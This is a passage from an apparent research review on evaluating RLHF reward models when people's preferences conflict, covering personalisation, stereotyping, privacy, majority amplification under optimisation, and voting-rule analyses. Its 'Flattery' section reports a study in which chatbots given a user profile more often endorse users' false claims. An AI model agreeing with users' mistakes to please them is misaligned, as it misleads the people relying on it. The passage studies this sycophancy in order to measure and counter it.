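Seven choices can't reveal much about someone's tastes if a model has to learn them from scratch. Some methods get around this by learning a few reward functions that everyone shares. The score for a particular person is then a weighted sum:

r_person = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

If r₁ rewarded brevity and r₂ rewarded warmth, for instance, the model would only need to learn how much weight a new user puts on each. Freedman cites a study in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate the weights. This works only for tastes the shared functions can express, and people who often change their answers would need more comparisons. Ryan and colleagues found that each additional choice in the Chatbot Arena data raised their judge's accuracy by about 0.8 points.

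#### Stereotyping

A model told someone's age or nationality may assume that they hold the typical view of that group. The Community Alignment survey found wide differences within each country, which suggests that this assumption would often be wrong. The evidence that demographic information helps is also weak. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably improve the match with that group's opinions. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and audit groups, but not to assume what their members think. A benchmark can follow this advice by giving the model only a person's past choices and using the labels afterwards to compare accuracy across groups.

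#### Privacy

Past choices are personal as well, and a chat history can reveal far more than someone's taste in answers. Zhang, Liu and August argue that users should control what a system remembers and when it uses it. Written personas make this easier than lists of numbers because users can read and correct them. Checking also makes the information more accurate. In a small test with 250 extracted facts, annotators accepted 58% before a second model flagged doubtful ones for revision, and over 90% afterwards. Benchmark builders could report a model's accuracy with different amounts of personal information so developers can see whether collecting more is worthwhile.

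#### Flattery

A model that learns what someone likes to hear may learn to agree with them when they are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 chatbots with messages that invite agreement. Adding a profile of the simulated author directly before each message raised inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

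People's choices may contribute less to the problem than this suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable response 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two responses did not differ in agreeableness. In Community Alignment, the two rates were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users in Chatbot Arena made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response was still preferred considerably more often.

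If a personalised benchmark used only people's own choices as labels, it would count a response as correct even when a user chose it because it agreed with their mistake. Builders can guard against this by adding pairs in which the user has a fact wrong and labelling them by the facts. On these pairs, a reward model should prefer the accurate response whichever user profile it receives.

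## Does accuracy on contested labels predict a better policy?

Developers care about a reward model mainly because of the policy it is used to train. Suppose 60% of people prefer style A, such as short answers, and 40% prefer style B. A reward model gets the highest possible accuracy by always scoring A higher, even if only by a tiny margin. A policy that maximises those scores will always use A, and the other 40% will never get the style they want.

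### How optimisation enlarges a majority

The penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point softens this effect less than one might expect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the policy that RLHF would reach in theory. If a share p of people prefer A and the reward model has learned that share exactly, then

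π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Here π is the trained policy's probability of using each style, π_ref is the starting policy's, and β is the strength of the penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is log(p/(1 − p)), and training multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/β). Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. The table shows how often the trained policy would use A if the starting policy used both styles equally.

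| Share who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without training. If a policy writes 16 responses, each equally likely to use A or B, and the reward model scores A slightly higher, the selected response will use B only when all 16 do. This happens on average once in 65,536 prompts.

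At these settings, a reward model that predicts a 60/40 split and one that predicts 95/5 often lead to almost the same policy. The difference matters more when the starting policy rarely gives answer A. If it gives A once in 1,000 answers and β is 0.1, the 60/40 prediction raises A's share to about 5%, while the 95/5 prediction raises it to almost 100%. Real training may stop well short of these theoretical shares.

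Enlarging a majority is useful when the minority votes are mistakes, because it keeps those mistakes out of the policy's behaviour. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason their method, which can make a policy match the split in votes, worked best at a setting between matching the split and standard training. Even when the votes reflect tastes, always using style A pleases more people per answer, on average, than mixing the two styles 60/40.

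The drawback of always following the majority is that people in the minority never get what they prefer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. If people split 60/40 on each and the three preferences are independent, a policy that follows every majority matches only about 22% of people on all three.

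### When the minority cares more

Votes show how many people prefer a response, not how much they would benefit from it. Suppose 60% of people prefer style A and would each gain 1 unit of benefit from getting it instead of style B, while the other 40% prefer B and would each gain 3 units from getting it instead of A. Compared with giving everyone the style they like less, always using A gives an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and always using B gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The majority label is A, so a reward model that favours A matches 60% of votes. One that favours B matches only 40%, but would produce a policy with twice the average benefit.

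Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but some low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

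More votes of the same kind can't fix this. Suppose half the people in one population gain 3 units from B and half lose 1, an average gain of 1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, an average loss of 1. Both populations vote 50/50. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also prove that preference learning ranks responses by average benefit when individual differences follow the same random pattern for every response. The Pell Grant example violates that condition because the grant matters far more to a few people than to everyone else.

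Asking people how strongly they prefer a response would help, although one person's "much better" may reflect a smaller benefit than another's "slightly better". Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Preference learning as a voting rule

With more than two responses, training has to combine many comparisons into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning over a mixed population ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others.

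The proof includes an example with three responses, in which the 10% of people who get little from B are among the 40% who get nothing from A.

| Response | Benefit | Average benefit | Wins against the others | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
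| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

A has the highest average benefit and beats each of the others in a direct vote, but B has the highest Borda count because it beats C by a wide margin. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores B about 0.15 points higher than A, which implies that 54% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. With β at 0.1 and a starting policy that uses all three equally, the trained policy would give B about 81% of the time.

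This ranking (B, A, C) matches 63% of votes across the three pairs, while A, B, C matches 70%. Training minimises the average penalty for misjudged probabilities, and when each response gets a single score, the scores with the lowest penalty don't always give the most accurate ranking.

The result also depends on which responses annotators compare. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a related problem with near-duplicates. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and adding more versions can change the learned scores of other answers. The survey's correction gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, though developers then have to decide what counts as similar.

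Training on majority labels changes the voting rule. If each label records what most of the population prefers, training ranks responses by how many others they beat, known as the Copeland rule. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. When only a few people label each pair, the winner depends on how many there are. With three people per pair, A wins 64.8% of its comparisons on average and B wins 66.2%, so B still comes first. With five, A wins 68.3% and B wins 65.4%, so A comes first.

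Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others dislike. This can be a sensible compromise, but Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A all voted for C over B, despite preferring B, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would come first.

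These results are for an ideal case with unlimited votes, where each response can have any score. A real reward model has to score every response with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under this constraint, some simple reward models can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

### Should a policy protect the worst-off group?

Maximising average benefit is only one possible goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone 2 units of benefit with one that gives half the people 3 units and the other half 1. The average is 2 in both cases. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group would choose the first response, because nobody gets less than 2.

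One comparison per person can't guide that choice, because an even vote can mean either that people are indifferent or that they hold strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify groups with opposing views, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

Methods that avoid scores don't necessarily protect minorities either. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote. When preferences form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, that policy mixes the responses. But when one response beats all the others, the unpenalised version always chooses it, even if it wins by only 60% to 40%.

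Protecting a minority may often require little sacrifice from the majority. In *Hidden Consensus*, annotators could accept any number of three responses. They accepted two or three in 225 of 321 cases, and on 79% of prompts, more than one response was acceptable to a majority. A policy could sometimes choose a response that both the majority and the minority accept, but a single "better" label doesn't show which responses those are.

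There is some weak evidence that pooling annotators with different preferences makes reward models less accurate. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 annotators who preferred short, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model trained on everyone's preferences was 56.2% accurate for the best-served group and about 40% accurate for each of the other two. Training a separate model for each cluster of similar annotators raised the three figures to between 63.5% and 73.1%. But the pooled model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, worse than guessing, so it was a poor baseline. Each group had 20 annotators, although the paper calls one of them the majority. The researchers didn't train any policies.

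### Evidence that accuracy helps

The best direct evidence for plain accuracy comes from Frick and colleagues, who developed PPE, the benchmark based partly on Chatbot Arena votes. They used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-ranked response became the "chosen" response, and one drawn at random from its ranking became the "rejected" one. The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning stage.

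Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, while the original model scored 1178. On Chatbot Arena's Elo-style scale, a 44-point gap means the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time.

A reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of its policy's score. Three other measures had some predictive value:

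- how closely the reward model's predicted win rates between chatbots matched the real ones
- how often it agreed with people about which of two chatbots was better when the difference was clear (confidence agreement)
- how many pairs of chatbots it could tell apart with confidence (separability)

Rank correlations between the predicted and actual rankings of the chatbots had almost no predictive value. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy does better because it tests individual choices, while the other measures combine many choices into an overall rating of each chatbot. Accuracy on human votes also predicted the results better than accuracy on problems with checkable answers.

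Overall, Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE scores and the policies' results. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by the kinds of prompt on which it was least accurate. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. With only nine reward models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The experiment also used only one base policy and one training method, and they warn that other methods may need different qualities in a reward model.

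For contested pairs, a bigger limitation is that the experiment measured success by aggregate votes. If two policies differed only in style and 60% of users preferred the first, it would lead by about 70 points, more than the gap between the best and worst policies in the experiment. The score would be the same whether the other 40% barely noticed the difference or found every answer useless. None of the measures assessed how well a reward model predicts the preference split on individual pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy is more useful than knowing the split.

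#### A weaker link in newer experiments

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the policies' improvement with another reward model. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 across several versions of accuracy and was sometimes negative.

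Shang and colleagues explain that some errors matter much more than others. Misjudging a response that the policy almost never produces has little effect. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because the policy might otherwise learn to produce it and take a long time to move to a better one. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when it ignored errors that were unlikely to do harm.

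These results don't directly contradict those of Frick and colleagues, since the training methods, policies and measures of success were all different. A reward model used as the judge also leaves out disagreement between people, because it gives each response a single score.

### Does information about agreement help?

Most research on this question has measured whether agreement information improves the reward model, not the policy. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) is an early exception. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries: high-agreement pairs, low-agreement pairs, a mix of agreement levels, and a random selection. On one low-agreement pair, 22 annotators split 11 to 11.

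The reward model trained on pairs with mixed agreement was the most accurate on a random test set, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on high-agreement pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. Labels on low-agreement pairs are weak evidence of which summary most people would prefer.

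The study also used the reward models to train a small summarisation policy, and the mixed set again gave the best results. But it judged the summaries by ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Nobody compared the policies' summaries directly, so the study can't show whether readers preferred them, let alone whether different groups did. The reward models also had no information about the level of agreement on each pair, so the study is about which pairs to include, not about teaching a model how preferences split.

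*ResponseRank* does use agreement on each pair. It ranks a batch of comparisons by how strongly the four MultiPref annotators agreed, then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs with more agreement. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over a standard Bradley–Terry model, and matched the standard model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the preference strengths that annotators reported raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

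In a control experiment, random rankings of the comparisons also improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, so some of the benefit there came from the training method itself. On RewardBench 2, only informative rankings helped. This is good evidence that agreement carries useful information about quality. But RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can spot wrong answers, and its items have no repeated votes, so the gain doesn't show that the model became better at recognising contested pairs.

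*ResponseRank* didn't train a language model policy either. It trained policies for small control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, where the strength of each preference came from the task's score. Those policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error. The paper cites evidence that RewardBench 2 scores predict how well policies turn out. But Shang and colleagues found similarly limited correlations when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

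When repeated votes aren't available, developers can try to estimate disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times, then trained a reward model to score the two responses further apart when the ten judgements agreed. They compared its predictions with people's estimates of how ten others would vote. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 on 44 pairs with one correct answer. The improvement is small, both the training and test data used estimates instead of real vote splits, and they didn't train a policy.

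### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains policies on equally accurate reward models that differ in how well they predict preference splits, then has separate groups of people judge the results. Two of Zhang and colleagues' reward models would suit this experiment. On MultiPref, their standard model and their mean-and-variance model trained on graded votes were almost equally accurate, but the second was clearly better at detecting contested pairs.

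The experiment would also need a policy that can use this information, because training that only maximises each response's average score would leave unused most of what the second model has learned about disagreement. A developer could subtract points from responses with a wide spread of scores, or have the policy ask what the user wants when opinion is likely to divide. A third policy could follow the same rule with the spreads shuffled between responses, to check that any benefit comes from knowing where people disagree.

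The researchers could group people by their earlier choices, such as those who usually prefer short answers and those who usually prefer long ones. Each group would then compare the policies' answers to new prompts. If the true win rate in a group were 55%, about 800 independent votes from that group would be enough to detect the difference from 50% roughly four times out of five, far fewer than the 12,190 votes in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

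If the policies had similar overall win rates but one did much better with the group it served worst, accuracy would have failed to reflect a difference that matters to users. If every group liked the policies equally, developers would have less reason to pay for repeated votes when choosing a reward model.
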